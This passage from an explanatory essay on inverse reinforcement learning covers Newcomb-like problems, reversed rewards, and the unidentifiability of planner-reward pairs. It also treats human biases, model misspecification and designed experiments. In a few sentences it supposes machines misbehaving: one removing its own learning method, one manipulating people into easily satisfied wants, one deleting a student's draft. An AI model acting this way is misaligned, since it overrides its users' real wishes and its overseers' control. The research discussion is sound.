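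The repair works much better if the agent actually faces that choice. Suppose the agent must commit, before the prediction, to taking either A alone or both. Its commitment now causes the prediction, so causal, evidential and functional agents all expect about $990,000 from the first option and $11,000 from the second. An agent that wants more money commits to A alone and one that wants less commits to both, so the learner can infer the sign of the reward without knowing which decision theory the agent uses. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that in the transparent problem, the ability to commit to one-boxing raises a causal or evidential agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010.

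### Inferring the theory, with help from simple cases

The learner could instead infer the decision theory along with the reward, or ignore Newcomb-like problems and learn only from simple cases. Each approach makes up for a weakness in the other.

MacDermott and colleagues work out what an agent following each of six decision theories would choose in Newcomb's problem, in the transparent version when the million is visible, and in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Their results assume that the agent prefers larger payoffs. An agent that prefers smaller payoffs would make the opposite choice in each case, as shown in the last column below.

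| Newcomb | Transparent | Copy | Theories that fit if it wants more | Theories that fit if it wants less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | A alone | Cooperates | Functional, updateless evidential | Causal |
| Both | Both | Defects | Causal | Functional, updateless evidential |
| A alone | Both | Cooperates | Evidential, updateful functional | None |
| Both | A alone | Defects | None | Evidential, updateful functional |
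| A alone | A alone | Defects | Updateless causal | None |
| Both | Both | Cooperates | None | Updateless causal |

Four of the six patterns reveal the sign of the reward, but the top two don't. Those two matter for the post because its two agents follow functional and causal decision theory. A functional agent that wants money makes the same choices in all three problems as a causal agent that wants to avoid it.

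A simple choice between $1 and $2, with no predictor involved, resolves the ambiguity. If the agent takes the $2, all six theories imply that it wants money, and the harder problems then narrow down which theory it follows. This depends on the learner considering only theories under which an agent picks the higher reward in simple cases. Mindermann and Armstrong drop that restriction, and then no set of environments is enough to identify the reward function.

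Simple cases probably can't reveal everything people value, as the post suggests. Choices between sums of money show nothing about how much someone cares about keeping promises or being trustworthy. Those values show up when we deal with people who form expectations about us, and this learner would discard those cases. It would also have trouble telling which cases to keep, because a choice is simple only if the agent doesn't think anyone's prediction depends on it.

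### Reading the agent's own evaluations

If the learner could read an agent's internal evaluations, it might not need to rely on choices. The post calls this circular because those evaluations are closely related to the reward the learner is looking for. That alone is a weak objection, since good evidence about something is usually closely related to it. The main difficulty is that the learner still has to interpret the numbers.

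Suppose the learner finds that a machine rates taking A alone 979,000 points above taking both. An evidential agent that values each dollar at 1 point and believes the predictor is 99% accurate would give this rating. So would a causal agent that values each dollar at −979 points, because it thinks taking both adds exactly $1,000. As with choices, the learner could distinguish the two agents by checking where the machine ranks doing nothing.

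The numbers may also reflect someone else's strategy. In Oesterheld's example, an overseer who can't see inside the boxes scores a machine. Suppose she follows causal decision theory. Once the machine has acted, she agrees with evidential decision theorists that a one-boxer has probably earned far more than a two-boxer. But if she scores the machine by that estimate, it will one-box, which she considers a mistake. To make it two-box, she has to give scores that don't match her estimate. A learner that interpreted those scores as estimates of money earned would be wrong about what she believes.

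Asking people is the nearest equivalent for humans, and their answers can mislead too. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two experiments on a game show version of the problem. Participants also had to imagine forgetting their choice and pick which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Anyone who wants money should hope to have refused the extra $1,000, since this means the million is almost certainly in the bank. Yet in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the $1,000 preferred to learn that they had taken it. A learner that treated these answers as evaluations of the outcome would conclude that nearly all of these people wanted to be poorer. It seems more likely that they were standing by their decision.

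### Averaging over many situations

A learner could also combine the agent's one-boxing with its other observed choices. The post accepts that this works if Newcomb's problems don't dominate the data. If the agent's choices follow a softmax rule, we can calculate how much evidence from ordinary choices the learner needs.

Let the reward be w times money, and compare a positive w with its reversal, −w. In an ordinary choice between two sums that differ by d dollars, the agent takes the larger with probability 1/(1 + exp(−wd/λ)) under w, and 1/(1 + exp(wd/λ)) under −w. Dividing the first by the second gives exp(wd/λ), the factor by which the choice raises the odds of w. To a causal learner with two actions in its model, one-boxing is simply a choice of the sum that is $1,000 smaller, so it multiplies the odds by exp(−1000w/λ). If the learner starts with even odds, they end up at

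exp((w/λ)(D − 1000N))

where N is the number of times the agent one-boxed and D is the total amount by which it came out ahead in its ordinary choices, minus any amount by which it came out behind.

One-boxing once therefore exactly cancels one ordinary choice worth $1,000, or a hundred worth $10 each. The million in box A doesn't count because the learner thinks the agent can't affect it. If box B held $100,000, one-boxing once would cancel a hundred ordinary choices worth $1,000 each. So both frequency and stakes matter. Someone who makes fifty sensible choices worth $5 each and then one-boxes once has D = 250 and N = 1, and the learner concludes that this person dislikes money.

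Even if the learner gets the sign of the preference right, it can misjudge the strength. Nine ordinary choices worth $1,000 and one instance of one-boxing look like the record of an agent that errs one time in ten, although this agent may never make a mistake. Averaging also does not help a learner that assumes optimal choice. One-boxing rules out every positive w and an ordinary choice rules out every negative w, so only indifference remains, however long the record is.

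### How common are such cases?

Newcomb-like choices are arguably normal in human life. People constantly reveal how they make decisions through their manner, habits and reputation, and others use this to decide whether to hire them, lend to them or live with them. These judgements don't have to be accurate, as long as unreliable people tend to come across as unreliable before they have the chance to let anyone down.

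For a case to resemble Newcomb's problem, the employer has to pick up on something that would have been different if the person had been disposed to act differently. If the employer instead notices an accent that happens to correlate with reliability, the case is more like the smoking lesion, because deciding to be reliable won't change the accent.

A commenter on the post wonders how many real decisions are close enough to Newcomb's problem to cause trouble, and suspects that the issue matters only if such decisions are the norm. Neal quotes two philosophers who are more sceptical. Arif Ahmed considers even a version with a 90% accurate predictor to be science fiction, and José Luis Bermúdez finds that none of the real-life examples proposed so far qualifies as a Newcomb problem. Neal himself considers such cases feasible, but thinks nobody is likely to set one up, for practical, ethical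 and financial reasons. Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, suggests that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

Machines may face more Newcomb-like situations than people do. Bell and colleagues mention reports of human drivers bullying self-driving cars, whose caution they have learned to expect. Bell and colleagues still think that most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like, since most of what surrounds a car responds to its actions rather than its policy. Oesterheld expects the choice of decision theory to make little difference in most situations, but notes that successful software usually exists in many copies, which makes dilemmas between copies easy to create.

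Adding up what people give up in Newcomb-like situations is more useful to the learner than counting the situations. If being predictable never leads anyone to give something up, a causal learner makes no mistake, however many predictors there are.

Surveys give some idea of how often people would make the sacrifice. The table's figures for philosophers come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, those for specialists in decision theory from *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, those for LessWrong respondents from *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, and those for other groups from *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. Where a row doesn't add up to 100%, the remaining respondents were undecided, gave another answer or didn't answer.

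| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% |
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| Non-philosophers, first experiment | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Non-philosophers, second experiment | 92 | 34% | 66% |

A learner that assumed any single theory would misread a large share of nearly every group. The last two rows also differ strikingly, given how similar the experiments were. The second experiment added a sentence explaining that the predicting machine collected its information before the show, and it recruited participants through a different website. It also tested them on all four outcomes, whereas the first asked only about the two in which the machine was right. Both experiments excluded more than two thirds of their participants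 for failing checks, and no real money was at stake in the choice.

The paper suggests that many people treat a very strong correlation as if it were causal until something reminds them that the predictor can make mistakes. If so, people who one-box for this reason are reasoning causally but have a false belief about the predictor. The learner would then need to find out what they believe, and inferring their decision theory wouldn't help.

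### The hitchhiker and the copy

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver who is very good at judging people finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. She will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she has no way to make him pay. Once they arrive he is safe, so paying gains him nothing, but if he weren't someone who would pay, he would still be in the desert.

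A learner observing the hitchhiker at the cash machine compares paying the driver with walking away. If he wants money, causal decision theory implies that he should keep it. Evidential decision theory implies the same because he already knows that the driver took him to town, just as the agent in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem already knows that the million is there. Even a learner that allows for both theories will therefore treat his payment as evidence that he dislikes money.

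The helpful extra action here is paying $2,000. Someone who dislikes money would choose it, while a functional hitchhiker who wants money pays exactly $1,000. When the causal learner sees him pay $1,000, it can infer only that he is indifferent to money, the same warning sign that "do nothing" produced in Newcomb's problem.

Paying $1,000 could also be a sign of gratitude or honesty, and offering more amounts may not separate these from functional reasoning. Changing what the rescue depended on would separate them. If the driver truthfully tells the hitchhiker that she would have taken him whether or not she expected him to pay, and asks for the $1,000 anyway, a functional hitchhiker who cares only about money will keep it, whereas a grateful one will pay.

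Cooperating with a copy of oneself is harder to interpret, because it looks like altruism rather than an odd dislike of money. With the payoffs used earlier, each player in effect starts with 1 point, and cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose both players also have a third action, which costs x points and gives the other player y. A selfish evidential agent expects its copy to do whatever it does, so it rates the action at y − x. A causal agent that values the copy's points as much as its own also rates it at y − x. These agents rank all such actions identically, so adding options that both players have can never separate them. (Weaker altruism is easier to detect. An agent that values the copy's points at 0.6 of its own would rather pay 0.1 to give 1 than cooperate, and a selfish evidential agent would not.)

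The learner needs an action that only one player has. After the game, for example, only the agent could have the option to give up 1 point so that its copy gets 2. The copy has no matching choice, so a selfish evidential agent refuses and the altruist accepts. The agent must know from the start that it will be the one with this option. If a coin toss decides who gets it, a selfish updateless agent would also accept, because under a rule of accepting, it loses 1 point half the time and gains 2 the other half.

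*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) presents a formal model that could describe predictors as well as copies. In this model, some parts of the environment have their own policies, which depend on the agent's policy through a function. For an exact copy, the function returns the agent's policy unchanged. A learner could use a similar model to infer the agent's reward function from its behaviour, but it would have to know which function the agent assumes.

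Economists face a related problem with ordinary people, who may cooperate because they ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Between identical players, this reasoning gives each action the same rating as evidential reasoning about a copy. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) used laboratory social dilemmas to estimate this "Kantian" concern separately from people's preferences about each other's payoffs. Their participants fell into two or three types, all of which showed the Kantian concern. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) finds that including this concern helps explain behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. A learner that can attribute cooperation only to altruism may therefore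 misread people even when no copies are involved.

### Agents that know they are being observed

So far the agent has ignored the learner. The last concern raised in the post is about a functional agent that knows a naive causal learner is watching and will later act on what it infers. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns the agent $1,000,000 and two-boxing earns $1,000, so the agent gives up one-boxing if being misread would cost it more than $999,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, the threshold is $979,000.

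A loss that large is plausible if the learner is a powerful machine that will manage the agent's affairs for years. When the agent two-boxes, the learner correctly infers that the agent wants money, but also takes its own causal assumption to be confirmed. It will then misread the next functional agent that doesn't know it is being watched. The post raises the concern that such a learner could make people less cooperative with each other. It adds that a machine that noticed this effect might judge its own way of learning harmful and try to remove it.

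A mild form of this already occurs on video sites. Bell and colleagues describe someone who wants to watch a cat video but doesn't, because the site would then recommend little else. The site may infer that this person dislikes cat videos. An extra action would help here too, such as an option to watch the video without affecting future recommendations.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent wants the learner to understand it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, who developed the idea, model a person and a robot as players in a game in which both receive the person's reward (Hadfield-Menell, interviewed by AXRP, 2021). Only the person knows what that reward is, so the person has a reason to choose actions that teach the robot about it, even if other actions would bring more immediate reward.

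Shared goals make it possible to solve the Newcomb problem but don't guarantee a solution. The best arrangement is for the robot to read one-boxing as a desire for money, because the person then gets the million and the robot learns what the person wants. But if the robot instead reads two-boxing as a desire for money, and being misread would be worse for the person than losing $999,000, a person who wants money does best to two-box. The robot's reading is then correct, so neither has a reason to change unless they can coordinate.

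The person may have a much cheaper way to show the robot their preferences. If the robot is the softmax learner from the averaging example, one ordinary choice with more than $1,000 at stake outweighs a single instance of one-boxing. The person can take box A alone, keep the million, and then choose $2,000 over nothing while the robot watches.

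## Can a reversed reward be ruled out when the agent's rationality is unknown?

Taking $2 instead of $1 shows that someone wants money only if people tend to take what they prefer. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) drop even that assumption. They model the agent's decision-making as a planner p, which can be any rule that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. Optimal choice and softmax choice are planners, as are rules that produce procrastination or pick the worst available action. With Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the learner had only a few decision theories to consider. In the 2018 setup, the learner knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, and looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

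Every reward R is compatible with the observed policy π, because we can pair R with a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, and the learner can narrow down the reward only by ruling out planners.

### Three degenerate pairs

Some of the pairs that fit explain nothing. Mindermann and Armstrong describe three, which look like this for the mouse that crosses to the cheese and stays there:

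| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and moves out of habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | It likes doing exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for any other | It dislikes everything it does and does it anyway |

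The greedy pair uses a reward that Cao and colleagues listed as a pathological solution. The agent gets as much of its own reward as possible under the greedy and indifferent planners, but under the anti-greedy planner it loses one point at every step.

### The reversed pair

For any planner p, Mindermann and Armstrong define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). It does with R whatever p would do with −R, so if p maximises reward, −p minimises it. Applying −p to −R gives

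−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

So if (p, R) fits, (−p, −R) fits too. A mouse that wants cheese and plans well behaves exactly like a mouse that wants to avoid cheese and always chooses what it wants least. We saw a special case earlier, where flipping the signs of both R and λ left a softmax agent's behaviour unchanged.

Changing the available options doesn't rule out a reversed reward. A planner's choice depends on the environment and the action set as well as the reward, but −p is defined separately for each environment, so −p with the reversed reward makes the same choices as p with the original reward in all of them. Suppose a customer ranks the three lunches good, bad and worse, and ranks having no lunch between bad and worse. A customer with the opposite ranking who always takes the option they want least will make the same choice from every menu. Both take the bad lunch over nothing,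 and nothing over the worse lunch.

In Newcomb's problem, "do nothing" revealed the sign of the reward because every theory the learner considered had the agent pursuing its reward. Here it is only one more action about which the two pairs can make the same prediction. Using it as an anchor with a known reward of zero doesn't help either, because −R also gives it a reward of zero. If the anchor's known reward is 3, the learner can rule out −R, but not −R + 6, which also gives the anchor a reward of 3 and would lead most planners to the same behavior as −R.

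Earlier, one strict preference was enough to exclude −R because the learner knew the planner p. That no longer works when the planner is unknown, so Mindermann and Armstrong add a third kind of unidentifiability to Amin and Singh's two. Changing the environment, for example by moving the walls of a grid, can resolve experimental unidentifiability, but no set of environments can separate (p, R) from (−p, −R).

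### How much could a machine lose?

Suppose a machine has to act for the agent without knowing the agent's reward. A policy's regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that reward. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, if any reward is possible, every policy has some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward. They were studying machines that see a corrupted version of their reward, and Mindermann and Armstrong apply the result to planners.

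The device that carries the mouse between chambers shows why the bound is a half. If the mouse wants cheese, the device can get it any value v between 0 and 9 when starting from the left, with a regret of 9 − v. If the mouse has the reversed reward, the best policy is to stay on the left, and the device's regret is v. The two regrets add up to 9, so at least one of them must be 4.5 or more. The general proof works the same way. It takes the reward and policy with the largest regret and flips the reward's sign.

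Tossing a coin at every step limits the regret to 4.5 in both cases. A device that commits to one of the two rewards risks a regret of 9. But this is a worst case, and it doesn't measure how likely the reversed reward is.

The paper's reviewers disagreed about how much this result adds. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Mindermann and Armstrong's submission argued that the result was essentially Everitt and colleagues' theorem with a planner in place of the corruption, and considered the result about simplicity the real contribution.

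### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A program that produces a fitting pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair comes close to this minimum, because its program needs to contain only the policy and a few short instructions, such as "ignore the reward".

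The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the pair it came from, so the two have almost the same complexity.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" produces the true pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such cases by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which operations like negating a reward or finding the best action add at most a small constant c to a program's length. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but the restriction seems fair, because designing a language that favours the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

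The size of c matters because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The prior could then strongly favour one of R and −R, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the true one. For example, if a language's built-in search finds minimums, the shorter program might be the one with the reversed reward. The same reviewer complained that c could be large and asked for an upper bound, but expected the central claim to survive.

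Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how far a person falls short of their goals in each situation, and human biases are intricate. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and their judgements may change with the order of the questions. A pair that matches our judgements therefore seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. If this is right, Occam's razor favours degenerate explanations, such as "this person wants nothing", over the reasonable one.

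The evidence for the conjecture is qualitative. The reviewer who had asked for an upper bound on c also found this assumption unjustified at first, but the authors' reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Mindermann and Armstrong show that counting running time doesn't exclude the greedy pair if planners can read the reward's source code. A planner could then recognise this kind of reward and run the policy just once, instead of working it out again for every action it compares. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others. It wouldn't exclude (−p, −R) either, since negation barely changes the complexity of either part.

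### Looking inside the agent

Evidence other than behaviour might separate R from −R. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house, which only one possible hand can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so whoever has the better hand wins the money.

Alice may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. Alice is rational in both cases, so the ambiguity here comes from not knowing her beliefs.

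If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This would settle the question as long as the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. That is a further assumption, and it is much harder to check in a brain.

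The same problem arises when a machine can influence the person it is learning from. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, they may now want the product, or their wants may be unchanged and the advert may have overridden their judgement. The purchase is consistent with both explanations. A machine that rewards itself for satisfying people could get more reward by adopting the first explanation, and might try to give people wants that are easy to satisfy.

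### What would break the tie?

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as rational or which rewards are plausible, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. From the fact that people regularly judge what others want and how irrational others are, and often agree, they infer that people must share normative assumptions.

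A very weak assumption is enough to exclude the reversed pair. Suppose we know that a thirsty mouse wants water, and it chooses the chamber with water more than half the time. A learner that considers only softmax planners can then conclude that λ is positive. If λ is also positive when the mouse is looking for cheese, the mouse's choices in that search rule out −R.

The learner has to assume that it knows the mouse's goal in one task and that the mouse plans similarly in the other. Behaviour can't prove either assumption, since a mouse might pursue water and also be bad at avoiding cheese, although this explanation is implausible. Assuming that the mouse does better than chance still leaves other errors possible. For example, if the learner considers every planner, the mouse might be seeking water but visiting the cheese out of habit.

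Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims without any experiments on people, and that existing methods perform well without guaranteeing that they recover the true reward. The point about performance is reasonable if the goal is imitation, because a machine that uses −p to pursue −R will copy the person perfectly. But the machine causes harm when it keeps −R and replaces −p with its own, more competent planner.

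Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, make the choice of assumptions explicit. In their framework, the researcher fixes some features of the agent as normative and lets the learner estimate others, such as biased beliefs or limited attention to new information. The results describe how the agent departs from the standard the researcher chose.

### Modelling particular biases

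If we know how people tend to go wrong, we can include those errors in the planner. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed methods that infer a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay matters much more if it comes soon than if it comes far in the future.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who has nine days to write a paper. Working on it has a reward of -1, relaxing has a reward of 0, and finishing brings a reward that falls slightly with each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or not at all, but this person leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes softmax choice assigns a very high probability to the person valuing the finished paper less than avoiding the effort. When the person does the work, the learner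 infers that all the behaviour was very noisy, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring about finishing.

A bias can also make someone appear to have the opposite goal. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) models a dieter whose impulsive side likes doughnuts and whose reflective side prefers a kale smoothie. The reflective side values the smoothie at 1 and the doughnut at −1, but the effort of resisting the doughnut subtracts ψ from the smoothie's value. The dieter chooses the smoothie only if 1 − ψ is at least −1, so when ψ is above 2, the dieter chooses the doughnut and appears to prefer it.

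If the snack is for tomorrow, the impulsive side cares less about it and resisting takes less effort. A dieter with ψ = 3 might then order the smoothie for tomorrow but eat a doughnut today. A learner that assumes rational choice and sees only today's snack infers the reverse of what the reflective side wants. Peysakhovich shows that such an error can lead a machine to offer help that makes the person worse off, and adapts an IRL algorithm to avoid it. Treating the reflective side's reward as the person's real one is a normative assumption.

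Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing sleep over it. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that attributes the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

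Biases can be useful to a learner that models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever its reward, so the learner can't infer anything about the reward from its behaviour. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger of two prizes, so the learner can tell which one it prefers.

### Learning the planner from data

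Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases without listing them in advance. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They point out that this isn't enough to exclude −R, because a demonstrator could minimise reward in every task. They therefore tested two further assumptions separately: that the learner knows the reward in some tasks, and that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

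Their learner used a neural network as an adjustable planner. In one version, it trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. In the other version, it first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Each task was a 14 × 14 grid with non-zero rewards in seven squares. Of the 12 simulated demonstrators, some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and half made softmax errors.

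The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Softmax demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network trained to follow softmax | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
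| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation, assuming optimality | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Without the assumption that the demonstrator was nearly optimal, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. They don't seem to have been reversed, because reversed rewards would have scored strongly negative. Yet the version without this assumption predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from the assumption. Testing predictions in new environments therefore wouldn't have revealed that its rewards were almost worthless.

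Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors introduced by the neural network outweigh the benefit of learning the biases. This is true for the optimal demonstrator, where the exact calculation scored about ten points higher, and for most biased demonstrators that made no random errors. But the exact calculation failed badly when the demonstrator made random errors, so both learned planners did better on average. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may not have the same biases in every task.

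### How wrong can the model be?

Even a good model of human planning will be wrong in places. Steinhardt and Evans describe several errors that could mislead a learner. The learner may misjudge which actions were available, as with the lunch menus, or whether something was a choice. If a pilot hits back by reflex when attacked, it isn't clear that this reveals anything about the pilot's values.

The learner may also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has already closed, the learner may infer that they wanted a walk. It may also infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords enjoys resetting them.

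Long-term plans are another source of error. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. If it gives boring work a probability of 0.99 each day, it fits the data better than the correct model whenever the correct model gives the person's actual behaviour a probability below about 0.946 each day. A modest error in the correct model's predictions can therefore make the wrong model look better.

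*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* determines exactly which errors each standard model tolerates, assuming unlimited data. The weaker of its two criteria for success requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

| The learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
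|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Softmax choice, with Q calculated for optimal later choices | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often | A wrong λ, if it is positive |
| Softmax choice with an entropy bonus | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

The condition on softmax choice in the middle column is a useful normative assumption. If an agent takes its best action more often than any other in every state, the learner can find the agent's optimal policies without knowing the formula behind its errors. An agent that minimises its reward violates this condition. So does the person who put off writing the paper, because on most days they waited even though waiting was the worse choice.

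Finding the optimal policies may not be enough if the available actions later change. Suppose levers A, B and C are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, but a bias leads the agent to pull A half the time, C 30% of the time and B only 20%. A learner that assumes softmax choice correctly infers that A is best but ranks C above B. If A breaks, a machine acting on the inferred reward will pull C, even though B is worth far more.

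A wrong value of λ only rescales the reward, as in the earlier lever example, but the scale matters if the machine also makes softmax choices. In that case, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that the loss grows with the square of the error in the expert's inverse temperature, 1/λ.

### Wrong discount factors and transitions

A learner with the wrong discount factor can fail even the weaker standard, as the example with states x and y showed. So can a learner with the wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a lever jams once in a thousand pulls, but the learner believes it always works. If rewards can depend on what happens next, the learner can give jamming a reward of 10,000 without affecting its predictions, because it thinks jamming never happens. Since the lever does sometimes jam, this adds 10 to the average reward for pulling it.

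These results are guarantees, so they must account for the worst reward that fits. A preference for small rewards would tend to keep a learner from selecting 10,000. Restricting the hypothesis space can also help. For example, if only one transition has a non-zero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it may do no harm.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presumed that small errors in the discount factor or transitions would usually have small effects, but left this for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* found that very mild errors in the learner's model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

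To measure these errors, it uses a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. We remove from each reward the parts that don't affect how policies rank, such as potential shaping, then rescale what is left to length 1 and halve the distance between the results. Two rewards that rank all policies identically are at distance 0. A constant reward has nothing left to rescale, so it is at distance 1/2 from every reward that ranks some policies above others. For any such reward R, R and −R are at distance 1, the largest possible. Comparing the reward values directly would be misleading, because 0.001R and −0.001R are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

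The learner can't avoid the problem by estimating everything from behaviour, because choices alone don't separate the discount factor from the reward. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone don't separate the agent's beliefs about transitions from the reward either.

### People who don't discount exponentially

Discounting with a fixed factor γ is called exponential. Research in psychology and economics suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what a learner can infer about such people when it knows how they discount.

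In one example, someone can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. Once at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. Every form of discounting except exponential can produce this kind of reversal.

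Someone buys a membership and doesn't use it. If a learner assumed optimal choice with exponential discounting and was given a reward of 0 for going home, it would infer that buying has a reward of at least 0, when the reward is really −1.

Knowing the correct discounting rule isn't enough either. Suppose the person makes softmax choices with λ = 1 and doesn't foresee the change of mind. They buy the membership 73% of the time and, if they buy it, exercise 27% of the time. Someone who enjoys buying the membership and never plans to use it would behave the same way if buying had a reward of 1, exercising −1 and the benefits 0.

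Help with exercising would be good for one of these people and bad for the other. Judged from the start, buying and exercising is worth 1 to the person who values the benefits, while buying and going home is worth −1. For the person who just likes buying, the first plan is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 1. If people discounted exponentially, their choice at the gym would show whether help would be good for them, because exercising is then worth doing from the start exactly when it is worth doing at the gym.

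Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents that don't discount exponentially, IRL usually can't determine enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even with unlimited data and the right model of how the agents choose.

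## Can designed experiments recover the reward, and what if they cannot?

Amin and Singh let the learner set the choices the agent faces, which most of the learners so far could not do. The learner can change where every action leads, and it then watches the same agent act optimally in each new environment. Amin and Singh prove that this learner can recover a reward on states to any precision, apart from its units and zero point, with few experiments.

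### A tournament and a series of gambles

The learner first pairs up the states. In each state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the paired state, as in the mouse's cage. If the agent stays in state s rather than moving to s′, then R(s) is at least as large as R(s′). One environment can contain all the pairs, and the learner sees what the agent would do in every state, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With d states, the learner needs about log₂ d experiments to find the best state and about log₂ d more to find the worst.

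The learner then measures every other state against the best and worst states, which it makes impossible to leave. In each remaining state, the agent can either stay or gamble. Gambling leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. If we set the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1, gambling gives an expected reward of p per step from then on, while staying gives R(s) per step. So R(s) is at most p if the agent gambles and at least p if it stays.

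Suppose A, B and C are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, as in the example where the maximum-margin rule gave B the same reward as C. The learner has found that A is best and C is worst, and now searches for the value of B:

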